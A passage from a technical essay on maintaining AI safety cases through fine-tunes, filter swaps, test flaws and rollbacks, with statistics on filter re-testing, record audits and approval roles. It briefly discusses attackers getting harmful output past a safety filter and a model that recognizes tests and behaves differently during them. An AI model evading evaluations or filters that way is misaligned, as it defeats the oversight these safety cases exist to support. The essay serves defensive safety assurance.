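### Change 1: a fine-tune

The developer fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations, which produces weights W2. E1 and E3 both came from W1, so C1 and A4 lose their support. C2 also loses its support, although nobody has changed the filter, and T has no support left.

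The developer can restore T by repairing either line of support. Suppose it chooses the filter and enters a carry-over argument, K1: "W2's harmful answers don't differ from W1's in ways that matter to the filter." As evidence, the developer collects 300 harmful answers from W2 and finds that F1 blocks all of them. Requests that W2 refuses don't count, because they don't test the filter. If a reviewer approves K1, E3 carries over to W2, and A4, C2 and T become supported again. C1 stays unsupported, so T now depends only on the filter.

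### Change 2: a new filter

The developer goes back to the starting release and replaces F1 with a cheaper filter, F2. E2 describes F1, so C2 loses its support. E1 doesn't depend on the filter, so it still supports C1, which is enough to support T.

The procedure would also remove C2 if F2 were an obvious improvement. The developer could then run the 3,000 stored answers through F2, which needs no new answers from the model and should take fairly little compute. A4 doesn't need another comparison, because the weights and the stored answers are the same.

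### Change 3: a flaw in an old test

An engineer discovers that the hacking test stopped each attempt after 20 commands, although many exercises need more. E1 is still an accurate record of what W1 did under that limit, but A1 is false, so this is revision rather than belief update. C1 loses its support for every version that cites E1, directly or through a carry-over argument.

T survives on the release with F1 but not on the release with F2, where C1 was its only support. The owner of the F2 release has to act as long as any customer still uses it.

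Suppose the engineer removes the limit and W1 solves 31 exercises. That result contradicts C1 for W1. For W2, C1 is only unsupported, since nobody has run the corrected test on those weights. But the carry-over rule restricts only supporting evidence, so the developer should still add the W1 result as an open defeater to C1 for every model descended from W1, and leave it open until that model passes the corrected test.

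In September, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on the health benchmark HealthBench because the evaluations had been misconfigured. If each score were stored with a hash of the test code and its settings, a developer could search for every other score from the same faulty setup.

Better testing methods can defeat A1 too. Under the EU code, testers should draw out at least as much ability from a model as the relevant attackers could, and major improvements in testing methods are a reason to update a Model Report.

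### Change 4: a return to the old weights

Customers complain about the fine-tuned model, and the developer redeploys W1 with F1. The hashes match again, so E1 and E3 apply without a new test. If change 3 hasn't happened, everything in the starting record applies again. If it has, A4 and C2 apply again, but A1 is still false, so C1 does not and T rests on C2 alone.

If the developer rolls back the weights but keeps a newer filter, the release is W1 with F2. After change 3, T is unsupported for that combination. An engineer who assumes a rollback restores safety could easily miss this.

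The old version may also lack evidence that the safety case now requires. Suppose that while W2 was in service, the developer added a test for requests written in code words. The developer has never run that test on W1, so any claim that depends on it is unsupported for W1 until someone does.

### What 300 clean trials show

In change 1, the filter blocked all 300 of W2's harmful answers. If it missed 1% of such answers, the chance of it blocking all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the filter misses less than about 1%. A single miss would have raised that limit to about 1.6%.

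C2's limit is ten times stricter, at fewer than 1 miss in 1,000. The original 3,000 answers were just enough to support it. A filter that misses 1 in 200, five times the limit, would still pass a test of 300 answers about 22% of the time. The re-test would catch a filter that had largely stopped working, but for smaller declines K1 relies on the similarity between the two models' answers. A reviewer who doesn't accept that can ask for about 3,000 new answers or a weaker C2.

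A filter that misses 1% of harmful answers can still fail to stop a determined attacker. If the misses are independent, someone who gets the model to produce 100 harmful answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 answers came from 30 requests, each reworded ten times, they might provide little more information than 30 trials, and the limit would then be about 9.5%. The answers also have to resemble those an attacker would seek, and running more trials can't establish that.

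Rare behavior is even harder to detect. Suppose the filter always fails on answers in a certain format, which appears once in 10,000 harmful answers. The chance that 300 trials include even one is about 3%. If a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it, the behavior might not appear even in a million trials.

Each re-test is also another chance for a bad release to pass. If 14 releases each had a true miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passed its 300 trials would be about 50%.

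### Measuring the record's own errors

A developer who re-tests only the claims marked unsupported will find false alarms but never a missed invalidation. To find both, the developer has to rerun every test after some updates. It should choose those updates at random, and only after the program has assigned the statuses, so that nobody takes extra care with them. The sample should include changes that everyone considers harmless, because people are most likely to have left out a link for those.

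Suppose a safety case has 40 claims and the developer audits five updates, which gives 200 checks:

| Status after the update | Claim fails its test | Claim passes its test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 9 | 51 false alarms |
| Supported | 3 missed invalidations | 137 |

Of the 60 flags, 51 were false alarms. The program was not necessarily wrong to raise them, because nobody had shown that those claims still held. But if one kind of change causes most of the false alarms, an engineer may be able to remove some links. The record also missed 3 of the 12 failures, and the developer should look for the link that would have caught each of those three.

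Some of the failures could be due to chance. Scores vary between runs, so the developer also needs to rerun the tests on a system that hasn't changed. If 2% of claims fail there, about three of the 140 supported claims would fail by chance, which is as many as the audit found. Repeating each failed test would help separate real failures from noise.

An audit can't reveal errors that the tests share. Before anyone discovered the 20-command limit, every rerun of the hacking test would have confirmed C1.

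### How finely to record assumptions

De Kleer's labels showed that one coarse assumption can hide a shared point of failure. Splitting every assumption as far as possible would also be a mistake, because someone has to maintain each part. Even 40 claims and ten system parts create 400 possible links to review.

In practice, an entry is worth splitting if a likely change would make one part false and leave the other true, and some claim needs only one of the parts. "The tested system is the deployed system" should be split because developers replace weights and filters separately, and C1 needs only the weights. With LoRA, a developer could also hash the original and added weights separately, but this doesn't help with C1, which depends on how the two behave together.

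If the product has parts beyond the four already hashed, the record should list those too. Lee and colleagues point out that document retrieval, tool interfaces and how people use a system all shape a model's behavior. A developer that connects the model to a web browser needs a hash for the browser's settings. It can't hash its users' habits, so those have to stay in the record as assumptions with a review date.

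Missing links will only become apparent over time. It makes sense to start with the claims directly below T, trace each back to a test or a stated assumption, and add detail wherever an audit or incident reveals a gap. Any assumption that C1 and C2 share deserves the most attention.

### Who may approve a carry-over argument

The engineer who fine-tuned the model knows best what changed, but also wants to release it. That person should be able to propose a carry-over argument but not approve it.

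*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) already separates similar roles. Executives such as a head of research or product may own a risk. Under the arrangement the code presumes adequate, a large company also has an executive who supports and monitors risk management and isn't responsible for research or product development. Someone else gives the board assurance that the process works. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, so they should already have people with these responsibilities.

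A colleague's approval is probably enough for a claim about the tone of a model's answers. But K1 restored T, so the executive who monitors risk, or someone who reports to them, should decide on it. The approver should see the raw results as well as the summary. The EU code requires Model Reports to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a reviewer of K1 could ask for the same from the 300 trials.

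A developer that updates its model every week may want to approve some changes in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration that allow planned updates to medical software if the maker shows beforehand that they will be safe. For the cyber case, an approver could accept any fine-tune on customer-service data that passes 3,000 filter trials and a fixed set of hacking exercises. The approval should expire after a set period, or sooner if an audit finds that an update made under it invalidated a safety claim.

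Audits also give approvers a track record. If full re-tests show that four of 20 approved carry-over arguments were wrong, the company has a reason to demand stronger evidence for the next one. Rejected arguments should stay in the record with the reason for rejection, so that nobody can hide the rejection by resubmitting the same argument to a more lenient reviewer.
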